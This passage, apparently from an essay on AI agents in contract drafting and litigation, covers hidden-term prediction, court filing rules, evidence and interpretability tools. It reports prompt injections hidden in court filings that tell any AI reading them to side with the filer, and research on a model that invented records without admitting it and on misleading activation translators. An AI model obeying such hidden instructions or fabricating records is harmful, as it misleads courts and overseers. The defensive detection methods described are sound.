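| The three original contracts, minus the hidden term | 88% |
| The same contracts, rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| Only the contract's title and the dispute | 68% |
| 119 recent commercial contracts, minus one term each | 87% |
| Those of the 119 whose hidden term followed the usual rule | 94% |
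| Those of the 119 whose hidden term departed from it | 60% |

The models were right 68% of the time without seeing the contract, which is 43 percentage points better than guessing. Seeing the contract added another 20 points. So about two thirds of their advantage over guessing came from knowing the usual terms of such deals, and one third came from the contract itself. On the law firm's fee, they did just as well without the contract.

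The text seems to matter most when the deal is unusual, but models also fail most often on such deals. In a separate test with yes-or-no questions, Arbel and Hoffman picked out disputes that models tended to get wrong without the contract. Supplying the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, a large improvement but still no better than random guessing.

### What redundancy is good for

The redundancy of prose, though sometimes criticized as repetition, may help readers restore what is missing from a contract. The information theorist Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, and the six fields of the late-delivery term could in theory fit into about 30 bits. Arbel and Hoffman compare a contract to a radio signal that a listener can reconstruct because enough of the message survives elsewhere. Their results suggest this benefit of redundancy, but the inference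 goes a step beyond their paper, which didn't compare prose with machine channels.

In the 30-bit version, the rate of 10.5% is encoded as 105, or 0001101001 in binary. If one digit changes to give 0000101001, the rate becomes 4.1%. That is also a valid rate, so nothing in the message reveals the mistake. In prose, an explanation such as "about 5% a day" would let a reader notice the mistake, or estimate the rate if the number were missing.

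Engineers can add redundancy to data more easily than a writer can. A content hash would detect the changed digit, and an error-correcting code could repair it, but these tools protect only what somebody put into the message. They can't help a court decide who pays to store the machines if the buyer's factory isn't ready and the contract doesn't mention storage, though a paragraph about why the buyer wanted a fixed delivery date might.

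The experiment doesn't prove that readers need prose to recover hidden terms. Readers can also infer some terms from others because of how people bargain. For example, a seller that accepts more risk usually wants a higher price, and a table of fields would preserve that link. Arbel and Hoffman didn't test readers on contracts reduced to fields. If readers recovered hidden terms from the fields just as often, the useful redundancy would come from the deal rather than the prose. Until somebody runs that test, it is safest to keep both the explanations and the fields.

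### Naming a model to fill gaps

Because models did so well, Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts accept model predictions as evidence. The side offering a prediction would disclose the model, version, prompt and settings, and the other side could run its own query. The judge would weigh the results with the other evidence and give reasons for the decision.

The parties could also agree on a model beforehand, in what the paper calls a "Choice of Model" clause. In the supply deal it might read:

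> If this agreement does not cover an event, or a term is ambiguous, the parties will first consult the model named in Schedule 4, using the prompt in that schedule.

Naming a model in the contract stops each side from choosing one that favors its reading after a dispute begins. Contracts already name outside sources, such as a particular dictionary, in a similar way. But the clause needs a rule about updates. Arbel and Hoffman would treat a reference without a version number as including later versions, so an update years after signing could change how the model fills a gap in the contract. Naming one version avoids this, but the vendor may retire that version.

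Naming several models gives less protection than it appears to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On five of the 119 contracts, all six models were wrong. If each model was right 87% of the time and their errors were independent, the chance of all six being wrong on at least one of the 119 contracts would be below one in a thousand.

Critics doubt that a model's reading is stable enough to rely on. Jonathan Choi reworded the same legal questions 2,000 times and found that models' judgments depended heavily on phrasing. Arbel and Hoffman recalculated the results of five disputes for one older model, GPT-4.1. At most 3% of rewordings changed the outcome in two of the disputes, 2% to 9% did in another, and 28% to 52% did in the remaining two. All five disputes came from hard-fought appeals, where a court would most want help.

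Even with a fairly stable model, a party can reword the prompt until it gets the answer it wants. If 5% of rewordings favour the seller, a seller that tries 50 has a 92% chance of finding at least one that does. Disclosing the prompt it chose wouldn't reveal the other 49. A clause that fixes the prompt in advance largely prevents this, which is probably the best argument for including one.

Arbel and Hoffman reply that people are inconsistent too. In Choi's data on the meaning of everyday words, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the group's average, and the models' answers were 20 to 24 points from that average. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that human readers agree, but it doesn't do much to address the seller's 50 prompts, because a party can't ask the same judge 50 times.

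James Grimmelmann and two co-authors object that no experiment can show whether a model has read a contract correctly, because there is no independent source of the right answer. The hidden terms are such a source, but only for terms the parties had agreed on and written down. A real gap may exist because nobody thought about the problem or because the parties couldn't agree, and then there may be no right answer.

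Arbel and Hoffman also limit their results to contracts written by people. A model can predict hidden terms from visible ones because both come from the same human bargain. If two agents wrote the supply agreement, a model might still predict the missing term very well, but its prediction wouldn't show what any person had wanted.

The companies can avoid much of this problem by consulting models before they sign. They could ask several models who pays for storage if the buyer's factory isn't ready, and have the managers write the answer they want into the contract. If every answer is that the buyer pays, but the purchasing manager expected the seller to, adding a sentence to the contract would cost much less than a lawsuit.

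## Preparing filings that courts, opponents and the public can read

Suppose the companies signed without settling the question of the ninth day. The machines arrive on 10 June 2027, nine days late, and the buyer sues for $105,000. The two companies could largely choose the form of their contract because they bore most of the risk. But the complaint will have other readers who never agreed to the companies' formats, including a judge, possibly an appeal court, and any member of the public who asks for a copy.

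### Why the parties' consent is not enough

The companies could agree to exchange pleadings as KV caches, but their agreement wouldn't bind the court. A US federal clerk can't refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong, but a judge can strike the paper or dismiss a claim that nobody can follow.

Courts have also refused secrecy that both sides wanted. In *Scott v Scott* (1913), the House of Lords held that a judge couldn't hear a marriage case in private merely because the parties consented. In *Baxter v. Abbott* (2002), a US appeals court refused to keep documents in a commercial appeal secret, although both companies had asked it to. Neither case was about file formats, but a filing in hidden states would be much like a sealed one, because the public couldn't read either.

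The UK Supreme Court gave two main reasons for open justice in *Cape v Dring* (2019). Open justice lets the public hold courts to account, and it helps people understand why judges decide as they do. The court added that lawyers now make so much of their argument in writing that people at a hearing often can't follow the case without the papers.

Judges also have to give reasons. After a US federal trial without a jury, the judge must state the findings of fact and the legal conclusions separately. English judges must explain enough for the parties and an appeal court to see why one side won. If the judge awards $94,500, both companies need to know which words in the contract led to that figure, and an appeal court must be able to check the reasoning.

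### The rules for a federal complaint and an English claim

| | US federal court | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A "short and plain statement" of the claim, in numbered paragraphs | A concise statement of the claim and the facts behind it |
| Signature | The party's lawyer, or the party if it has none | A statement of truth, signed by the party or its lawyer |
| Format | Normally a PDF sent through the court's filing system | Fully legible and normally typed, with numbered pages and paragraphs |
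| Language | English in practice | English, or Welsh in Wales |
| Public access | Online for a small fee, unless a judge seals the document | A copy of the claim from court records, normally once the defendant has responded |

No general federal rule requires court filings to be in English, because hardly anyone has tried to file in another language. The exception is Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish and a federal statute requires English in the federal court.

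A lawyer who signs a complaint in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the legal arguments have a serious basis, the facts have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation, and the filing has no improper purpose such as harassment. A judge can penalise a lawyer who signs without checking. In England, anyone who signs a statement of truth without honestly believing the facts risks up to two years in prison for contempt of court. An AI agent can fill in a signature block, but it has no law licence and can't be imprisoned.

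The English rules also cover evidence that the judge can't read. A party relying on a witness statement in a foreign language has to file the original with a translation, and the translator has to vouch for the translation. The buyer could file structured messages in the same way, with a readable version and a statement from someone who knows the definitions. For a latent message, the buyer would struggle to find anyone who could honestly vouch for the translation.

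### How Parliament replaced Latin and court hand

English lawyers once argued in Law French, a professional dialect descended from Norman French, and kept records in heavily abbreviated Latin, written in a script called court hand. This compact system worked well for people trained to use it.

In a statute of 1362, Parliament complained that people didn't know what lawyers were saying for or against them, because few understood French. The statute required lawyers and judges to speak English in court but left the written record in Latin. In 1650, after the Civil War, Parliament required English for records too, but this law lapsed when the monarchy returned ten years later.

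The lasting change came in 1731, with the Parliament of Great Britain's *An act that all proceedings in courts of justice*, usually dated 1730. The act blamed "many and great mischiefs" on proceedings in an unknown language and on a script that only lawyers could read. People summoned to court could not understand the case against them, which put their lives and fortunes at risk. From 25 March 1733, court documents had to be:

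- in English, "not in Latin or French";
- in an ordinary legible hand, like the one used for acts of Parliament, and not in court hand;
- in full words, without abbreviations.

Anyone could sue an offender for a penalty of £50. Cases that began before the change were partly in Latin and partly in English. A mistranslation in one of these cases didn't void the proceedings, and the parties could correct it at any time for reasonable costs. Admiralty courts could still use Latin in papers they sent overseas, where foreign officials were more likely to understand it than English.

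A defendant in 1730 could already pay a lawyer to explain the Latin, but Parliament evidently didn't think that was enough. The same objection applies to a filing that people can understand only by asking a model what it means.

The bill met opposition at the time, including a 1731 pamphlet titled *Reasons for deferring or amending the bill*. The jurist William Blackstone later complained that using English cost more. Lawyers could write only a set number of words on each taxed sheet of paper, and English needs more words than Latin. The three words *secundum formam statuti*, for example, became seven, "according to the form of the statute".

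This is an early version of the efficiency argument for machine channels, with a tax on sheets instead of a charge per token. If a 3,000-token complaint could shrink by Blackstone's ratio, to three sevenths of its length, a model writing 50 tokens a second would save about 34 seconds.

Blackstone also doubted that the reform had worked. In 1768 he suspected that ordinary people knew as little about law as before, while many clerks could hardly read a record from the reign of George I, which had ended only 41 years earlier. The complaint about ordinary people has some force, since readable contracts mostly go unread too. The complaint about clerks is more of a warning to anyone who keeps records in a special format, because people lost the ability to read court hand within a working lifetime of giving it up.

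Parliament relaxed the rules in an amending act, whose text the Maryland State Archives hosts. The act let lawyers keep the customary names of writs and other technical words, such as *habeas corpus*, if they wrote them legibly. It also limited the penalties to court hand and foreign languages, so abbreviating a word no longer carried a £50 penalty. Lawyers could keep some of their shorthand as long as the rest of the document was readable.

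### Structured data around a readable document

Modern courts already use machine-readable data. When the buyer's lawyer files a federal complaint, a civil cover sheet goes with it. Its main entries would look roughly like this:

```
basis_of_jurisdiction: 4    (parties from different states)
nature_of_suit: 190         (other contract)
demand_usd: 105000
jury_demand: no
```

The lawyer also selects the type of document and enters the parties' names in the filing system. Software uses this information to open the case, send notices and count the court's contract disputes. But the cover sheet doesn't replace or add to the complaint, as the form itself states. If the lawyer mistakenly types 150000 on the cover sheet, the buyer's claim is still the $105,000 in the complaint. Courts have thus already settled which text controls, while the companies had to settle this themselves in their contract.

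Many US state courts use Electronic Court Filing, a technical standard in which each message has labelled fields about the case and an attached document for people to read. England's Money Claim Online, a service for simple debts, limits the facts of a claim on its online form to 1,080 characters, or about 180 words, which is enough to explain an unpaid invoice.

Machine-readable fields work well in these systems because they cover facts that every case has, while the argument stays in prose. A court could reasonably ask for more fields. In a dispute over late delivery, for example, fields for the due date, the delivery date and the amount claimed would let software check the arithmetic. The buyer would still need prose to explain why it counted five periods in nine days.

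### Arbitration between agents

The companies have more freedom if they use arbitration instead of going to court. A private tribunal decides the dispute, normally without an audience, and the parties choose most of the procedure. They can usually agree that the arbitrators need not give reasons. The case for using machine form in a dispute is therefore strongest in arbitration, particularly for small claims that would cost more to argue than they are worth.

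Kotecha (2025), in *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, proposed a format for such cases. Agents file claims, responses and evidence as JSON messages, and people or AI systems decide them. For technical disputes with a fixed damages formula, an expert could establish the facts and apply the formula. The buyer's claim would include fields like these:

```
claimType: LATE_DELIVERY
claimAmount: 105000 USD
contractReference: (link to the signed agreement)
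breachDetails: "Due 1 June 2027, delivered 10 June 2027"
```

The last field is ordinary prose. Although the protocol is designed for disputes between agents, Kotecha also requires every award, the tribunal's final decision, as both JSON and a human-readable PDF. The sample award comes from two AI judges and one human, and has space for the full findings and legal reasoning.

Each file has its own content hash, so both would match their hashes even if the amount ordered were $105,000 in the JSON and $94,500 in the PDF. The companies should therefore agree beforehand that the PDF prevails if the two differ.

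This was one person's draft, it expired in April 2026, and Kotecha's company provides the service it describes. It also needed a closer read before publication, because it says binding decisions would be enforceable under the "Federal Dispute Act", which doesn't exist. Kotecha presumably meant the Federal Arbitration Act, and somebody seems to have replaced "arbitration" with "dispute" throughout.

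The protocol leaves enforcement to national law, which gives the parties little freedom. If the seller doesn't pay, the buyer has to ask a court to enforce the award. A US party that wants a court to confirm an award must file it along with the arbitration agreement. If the seller's assets are abroad, the buyer will probably rely on the New York Convention, a treaty with more than 170 member countries. Article IV requires the buyer to supply the award and the agreement, plus a certified translation if they aren't in an official language of the country concerned, and there are no sworn translators for a model's hidden states.

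A tribunal made up only of AI systems could also cause problems, since French law, for example, requires a human arbitrator in domestic cases. The American Arbitration Association has a human arbitrator review draft awards from the AI arbitrator it launched in November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents. The companies could let agents exchange everything in data fields, as long as a person signs a readable award with reasons. Writing those reasons would add little to the cost, and the company that has to pay is more likely to pay if it understands why.

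### Judges who use AI, and text that only software sees

The case for prose may look weaker if a judge's software can read data. Courts have started to use such software, though mostly with limits. In England and Wales, AI may support court work but not replace judicial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reported that Colin Birss, the judge who led that policy, promised a "cautious but positive" approach.

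Some South African judges began using AI before the judiciary had a final policy on it. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes one judge who had ChatGPT reconcile car payments and another who tested it on doubtful citations, and reports that the policy was still a draft in October. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (Polity, 2026) discusses a separate judgment in *FJL v TGO*, in which Judge Opperman argued that the judiciary should control how courts develop, buy and use AI so that human oversight and independent reasoning remain central.

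A judge who decides from a summary depends on the text the software read, which can differ from what is on the page. In August 2026, a court in Connecticut penalised a man who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer. According to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026), he had put instructions in white 3-point type in a filing, telling any AI that processed it to agree with him. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, quotes one that began "if this document is inputted to an AI model". The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and took away the man's right to file electronically. The case is believed to be the first of its kind in a US court. LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) describes a shift from contaminated AI outputs to contaminated inputs.

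Software can also detect instructions hidden in filings. In Brazil, a court's AI flagged a hidden instruction to scrutinize a filing only superficially, and the lawyers responsible were fined $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

Hidden text is a form of machine-to-machine communication. It passes from a litigant's file to the judge's software, and the opponent normally never gets a chance to answer it. A KV cache attached to a complaint would have the same defect on a much larger scale. A court that uses AI to read filings can protect itself with a simple comparison:

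1. Extract the text that software finds in the PDF.
2. Turn each page into an image and use text recognition to read what a person would see.
3. Flag any words that are in the first version but not the second.

A court could check a filing for hidden text by comparing the text extracted from the file with the text that recognition software reads from images of the pages. White text on a white page would appear only in the extracted text. Some of the differences will be recognition errors, so a person has to look at them. The court could also give its AI only the text from the images.

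The same comparison helps the party that files the document, because lawyers can unintentionally leave hidden text in a file. If someone draws a black box over the buyer's price limit of $215,000, the number may still be in the file. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, a former chairman of Donald Trump's presidential campaign, filed a brief with blacked-out passages that reporters could read by copying and pasting them.

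### Invented citations and rules on AI drafting

Language models sometimes cite cases that don't exist. By 9 June 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected 1,598 court decisions worldwide about material invented by AI, as Goodman reported in the *Law Gazette* that month. Of these, 1,115 were in the United States and 59 in the UK. His database includes only cases that a court noticed and wrote about, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

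In *Cork v Smith*, a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons, a large firm, gave an English court inaccurate material from an AI tool. When the judge queried a citation, the lawyer sent an explanation that was also AI-written and inaccurate. The chat transcript, which the judge could see, contained repeated reminders to check citations against authoritative sources. The lawyers in charge of the case didn't know that their colleague had used AI. The reminders were evidently not enough without a check by someone else.

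Goodman reports that Alex Smith of the software company iManage expects invented material in court to be caught because the two sides are adversaries, whereas a mistake in a contract may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. This is a strong practical argument for readable filings, because the opponent's lawyers do some of the checking at their own expense.

Courts disagree about whether lawyers should also disclose that they used AI. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the body that advises on civil courts in England and Wales, compares several approaches:

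| Court | Rule |
|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | Disclose the use of generative AI on the first page of a brief |
| One magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Name the tool, explain how it was used, identify the passages it generated and certify every citation |
| Singapore | No disclosure in advance, but the court may ask for a declaration that the user followed its guidance |
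| New South Wales | State in a witness statement that AI did not generate its content; verify the citations in written submissions |

The Pennsylvania order gives the judge the most information, but it would be hard to comply with in the supply case. If one agent drafted a paragraph, another shortened it and a lawyer rewrote half of it, nobody could identify "precisely" which portion AI had generated. Similarly, the Council's working group feared that, with AI becoming part of ordinary legal software, declarations would raise more questions and cause delay. It preferred that each claim and written argument name a lawyer who takes responsibility for it.

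Garfield Law, an English firm, already uses its AI platform to produce simple court documents, including particulars of claim, and named solicitors remain accountable for them. Penalties for false citations range from a public reprimand or a costs order to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

The Council's final report in October 2026 kept this position, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the Council also rejected a general duty to name the AI tools used. The committee that writes the court rules has not yet turned these recommendations into a practice direction.

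Witnesses are treated more strictly because their evidence is supposed to be in their own words. A witness of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of the statement. For example, the purchasing manager may remember only that the late-delivery clause was meant to be tough. If an agent expands this into a clear recollection that each two-day period counted from its start, the statement would present the agent's argument to the judge as the manager's memory.

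It isn't clear what counts as "influenced". Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports concerns that the word could cover routine preparation and research. For expert witnesses, the Council recommends a declaration detailed enough for the other side to test the evidence. Within days of the report, an English judge told experts to be open about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

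AI has also made readable text very easy to produce, but a judge may not have time to read a 200-page claim even if every sentence is clear. Birss has suggested a strict page limit for people without lawyers to outline their cases, because judges are struggling with claims drafted by AI.

### The late-delivery dispute as a complaint

If the buyer and seller are from different US states, the buyer can sue in federal court only if more than $75,000 is in dispute. The buyer's claim for $105,000 qualifies, and the seller's unaccepted offer of $84,000 doesn't change that. If the seller had already paid the $84,000, only $21,000 would be in dispute and the buyer would have to use a state court.

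The central part of the complaint could be four paragraphs:

> 8. The Agreement required the Seller to deliver ten MX40 machines, worth $200,000, by 1 June 2027.
>
> 9. The Seller delivered all ten machines on 10 June 2027, nine days late.
>
> 10. The Agreement requires the Seller to pay 10.5% of the value of late equipment "for every 2 days of delay". A period counts once it begins, and five periods had begun by 10 June.
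>
> 11. The Seller therefore owes 5 × 10.5% × $200,000 = $105,000. In the alternative, if the penalty accrues in proportion to the delay, the Seller owes $94,500.

The seller's lawyers can answer each paragraph separately. They would probably admit paragraphs 8 and 9 and deny 10 and 11. The judge could then see that the case is about how to count periods.

The buyer's agents have produced much more material than this, and most of it doesn't belong in the filing:

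| Agent output | What to do with it | What a person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | Attach the complete text | That its content hash matches the signed file |
| Delivery data | Attach a printed table if needed | The date against the signed delivery note |
| Penalty calculation | Write out the arithmetic in the complaint | The result, by hand |
| Messages about "every 2 days" | Consider attaching them if they are in words | That the exchange is complete and contains no privileged material |
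| Seller's $84,000 settlement offer | Leave it out | Whether any exhibit mentions it |
| Agent's legal research | Keep it private | Every case it cites, in an official source |
| KV caches and latent messages | Leave them out | Whether the complaint relies on anything found only there |

An agent could easily make the mistake of filing the settlement offer, because it looks like proof that the seller owes at least $84,000. Under the federal evidence rules, the buyer generally can't use an offer to settle a disputed claim to prove how much the other side owes. The buyer can print the delivery data fields, because the same rules treat a printout or other output "readable by sight" as an original if it accurately reflects the stored data. A printout of a cache would technically be visible, but it wouldn't prove when the machines arrived. The buyer has to preserve what its agents exchanged even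 if it files none of it.

A model could write the complaint in about a minute. The lawyer who signs it will need longer:

1. Read the final PDF from beginning to end, not an earlier draft or a summary.
2. Look up each case and rule, and read the passage that the complaint relies on.
3. Compare every date and amount with the attached documents and the cover sheet.
4. Remove private details, such as all but the last four digits of a bank account number, and run the hidden-text comparison on the result.
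5. Check whether the court or the individual judge requires a statement about AI.
6. Sign.

In an English case, the purchasing manager could sign the statement of truth for the company. If the manager knows the 10 June date only from an agent's report, the manager should look at the delivery note before signing.

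## Keeping a record of what the agents exchanged

The complaint about the nine-day delay relies on the signed agreement, which may be all the buyer needs. Other disputes about the same sale would depend on what happened before anyone signed:

- Mistake: the seller's agent offers the machines at $2,000 each instead of $20,000. A court needs the price messages and the purchasing manager's instructions to the buyer's agent.
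- Authority: the buyer's agent agrees to pay $225,000, although the manager's limit was $215,000. The seller needs proof of what the buyer told it about the agent's powers.
- Misrepresentation: the seller's agent writes that all ten machines are in stock when the factory hasn't built them.
- Negligence: the buyer's system loads the cache from another supplier's file, and the drafting agent uses the wrong penalty rate.

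Nobody could tell from the signed agreement which of these had happened. Courts often refuse to let earlier messages change a complete written contract, but they generally consider those messages when a party claims a mistake or a misrepresentation.

### Preserving and disclosing messages

In US federal courts, a party that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information. If it fails to, and the lost information cannot be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to repair the harm. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to presume that the lost messages were unfavourable, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. In England, lawyers must tell their clients to preserve documents as soon as litigation is contemplated, including files that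 the client would normally delete.

These duties may start too late for the supply deal. The companies sign in January 2027 and the dispute begins in June. If the buyer's system deletes messages after 90 days, the last messages from before the signing will be gone by early May. The buyer will have broken no duty, because nobody expected a lawsuit then, but it will have lost the message in which the seller's agent explained "every 2 days". The companies therefore need their own retention rule.

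The seller can ask for anything the buyer still has when the dispute begins, if it is relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the case. Rule 34 covers data that a person can use only "after translation by the responding party into a reasonably usable form". Its drafters had older computer formats in mind, but the seller could argue that the buyer has to translate a KV cache. The buyer could reply that this would cost too much or that nobody can do it reliably.

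A cache that exists only in working memory, as many do, may still be covered by discovery rules. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California held that user data in a web server's working memory was electronically stored information. The court ordered the website's operators to start saving the data but didn't penalise them for not saving it earlier.

### Getting the record admitted as evidence

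The buyer also has to show that its log is genuine. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), it can describe the system that made the log and show that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of testifying. If the agents exchange messages in text, an engineer could certify that the system saves each message as sent. The buyer could then use the log to prove what the seller's agent wrote about its stock, but not that the statement was true.

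Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, doubts that data logs, model weights or a model's explanations would meet legal standards of proof. This seems too pessimistic about logs, since courts already accept certified computer records. The objection is fairer for explanations. A translation of a model's hidden state, for example, is closer to an expert's opinion than to a copy of a message.

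If an expert witness relies on such a translation, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. The rules leave a gap when no expert testifies. For example, no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, an example from law professor Jeffrey Bellin's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

Proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in May that most commenters considered that term too broad. It recommended no action for the time being and revised the draft. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires reasonable notice to the other side and requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence,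 though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

The rule is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible effective date more than three years away. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rulemaking, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. But the draft still gives the companies a good idea of what a judge would ask about a translated cache, particularly how often the translator is right.

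### Translating hidden states into text

Nikolaou and colleagues used the token-by-token search described earlier to recover every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states of a small model. Such a search would show which old contracts the price agent read, but not what it concluded in latent steps.

For those steps, researchers have tools such as the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state and lists the tokens the model seems closest to writing. Another tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, such as "What penalty rate is this about?" *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of such free-text answers are too generic to check.

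Anthropic's natural language autoencoder writes a description without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model under study as a pair. The first, V, describes a hidden state h in words. The second, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces

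error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers measured how much of the variation between hidden states the pair can rebuild. Their translators scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average state and 1 is perfect.

The translator's descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model suspected the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. In a test reported in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a model clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a record without admitting it. Some descriptions of its hidden states contained phrases such as "mock license records". On honest transcripts, the method raised a false alarm about 1% of the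 time. A lawyer who suspects that an agent made something up could use such a tool to decide where to look.

It is much less reliable for finding a number. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports that the Opus 4.6 translator's claims about the text the model was reading were true 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named people or things and 24% for details, which would include a rate of 10.5%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so a reviewer should read several descriptions instead of one.

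Checking one short clause this way takes time. If three agents each take 40 latent steps, they produce 120 hidden states to describe. At up to 150 tokens each, the limit Bazzani and Mossing used, the descriptions could run to 13,500 words.

### Why a fluent translation can be wrong

The training rewards a description if the second model can rebuild the hidden state from it, whether or not the description is true. Suppose V always writes "12%" when the hidden state represents 10.5%, and R has learned to turn "12%" back into that state. The reconstruction is perfect, but anyone who reads the description gets the wrong rate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a state while describing it falsely. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more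 generally that consistently swapping the meanings of words leaves every reconstruction score unchanged.

The study of robustness came close to producing this in practice by first training a translator on deliberately false descriptions, then training it in the usual way. By the end, 99.3% of the translator's claims were still implausible, but it rebuilt 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for a normally trained translator. One likely reason is that its descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, which was enough for much of the reconstruction. The test used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents.

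Denamganaï also tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from fluent rivals with one or two claims changed. The reader was a language model acting as judge, and the score was

gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

| What the judge read | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92% to 100% |
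| Autoencoder's description, Gemma-3-12B | about 25% |
| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| Autoencoder's description, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| Logit lens | at most 7% |

Readers of the descriptions did much better at identifying the conversation a hidden state came from. In the supply deal, a reviewer might therefore learn from a translation that the message was about late delivery, but probably not whether the rate was 10.5% or 12%.

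The results were no better for questions about causes. When a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer, a simple classifier could detect this from the hidden state, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint. A court deciding a negligence claim would want to know what influenced an agent's output, such as whether the other supplier's file caused the wrong rate.

Translators are improving. Bazzani and Mossing made their translator's descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a reward, in the last 50 rounds of training, for claims that another model could verify. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. None of their changes made the translator better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused an error.

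A translator is also specific to one model. But Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that one could be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, with a noticeable loss only for the largest of the four models tested. Latent steps may be harder to translate than the hidden states used by Denamganaï and Bazzani and Mossing, which came from models processing ordinary text.

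### Rerunning an agent without the message

An expert could learn something about a latent message without translating it by repeating the July 2026 audit's comparison on the drafting agent. If the agent writes "10.5%" in 95 of 100 runs with the original message, but in only ten with no message or a message from another supplier's file, the figure probably came from the original message. The expert would need the saved cache, the same model version and the same prompts and settings.

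*LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison to test LatentMAS. Removing only the latent steps, while keeping the earlier agents' prompts in the final agent's context, raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 72.9% to 79.2% with Qwen3-4B and from 64.2% to 81.6% with Qwen3-8B. The method's original results were considerably more favourable. Much of the 8B model's lost accuracy seems to come from the step that converts hidden states into inputs, though the method's designers had found that step helpful.

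Even a correct translation reading "10.5%" would not prove that the drafting agent relied on it, so the rerun is probably the better evidence.

Text logs can also omit reasoning that shaped a result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy it acts on. But when agents communicate in text, the court can at least read exactly what the drafting agent received.

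### Who is responsible for what an agent does

What the record must prove depends on who is legally responsible. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the standard American restatement of agency law, argues that an AI agent is an instrument that its developer creates and its user deploys, not the legal agent of either. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews her argument. Legal agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, in which the agent owes duties to the principal and can be liable for losses. Software has no legal capacity or assets. If DeMott is right, the buyer is responsible for its agent's messages much as it would be for any other tool, and the seller mainly has to prove that the messages came from the buyer's system.

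DeMott would still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority from agency law. It binds a company if the company's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that someone could act for it. Mik doubts that this fits, because people may not see a company and its software as separate entities. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal treated an airline's chatbot as part of its website and held the airline responsible for wrong advice about refunds. The passenger had kept a screenshot of the chat. Mik expects apparent authority to be even harder to apply when two AI agents deal with each other.

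Treating software as a legal agent could also mean that the buyer is taken to know everything in the old contracts its price agent had read, because the law normally assumes that a principal knows the important facts its agent knows. DeMott suggests that this could simplify litigation, but Mik is cautious because it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows". A list of the documents the agent read would be a practical substitute for that.

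Others want to use more of agency law. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies both agency law and the economics of delegating work to people whose interests may differ from one's own. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes adapting agency law to AI over time. A court taking this approach would want to see the agent's instructions and limits, including any that its user never saw. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that sets up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer.

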